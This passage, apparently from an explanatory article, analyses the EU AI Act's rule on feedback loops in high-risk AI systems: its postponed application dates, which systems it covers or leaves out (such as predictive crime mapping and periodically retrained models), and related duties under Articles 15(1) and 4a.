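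The rule isn't in force yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of the rule.

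The rule leaves out a good deal:

| System | Position under the feedback-loop rule |
|---|---|
| A hiring tool launched in 2028 that keeps learning from new hires | Covered |
| The same tool, trained once on fixed data | Not covered, though the general duty of accuracy applies |
| A private company's high-risk tool already in use before the rule applies | Covered only after a significant change to its design |
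| A public authority's high-risk tool already in use | Must comply by August 2, 2030, if it keeps learning |
| Software that forecasts where crime will happen | Not named in Annex III |

The last row is surprising because policing is the standard example of a feedback loop. Annex III, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers police tools that assess a person's risk of offending, but has no entry for maps of where crime is likely.

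The case for classifying job advertising systems as high-risk is stronger. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission interprets the employment category broadly and includes targeted job ads in it. The Commission does so in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, which also state that human involvement does not by itself exempt a system. Meta could still argue that its delivery system is a general advertising tool that happens to carry job ads.

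The rule's most important limit may be that it applies only to systems that keep learning. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as covering online learning, in which a model updates itself continuously. Many companies instead train a new version every year on the previous version's decisions. This creates the same feedback loop in larger steps, but a company could argue that each version is a finished product that doesn't learn after release.

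Nolte and colleagues suggest that such companies may still have to address feedback loops under Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. This protection is weaker because a loop can make a system look more accurate while the gap between groups grows, as in the repayment example from *Performative Prediction*.

Since July 27, 2026, a new Article 4a has allowed companies and authorities to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems that aren't high-risk, it mentions outputs influencing later inputs as a particular reason to do so, but it doesn't require anyone to check for bias.
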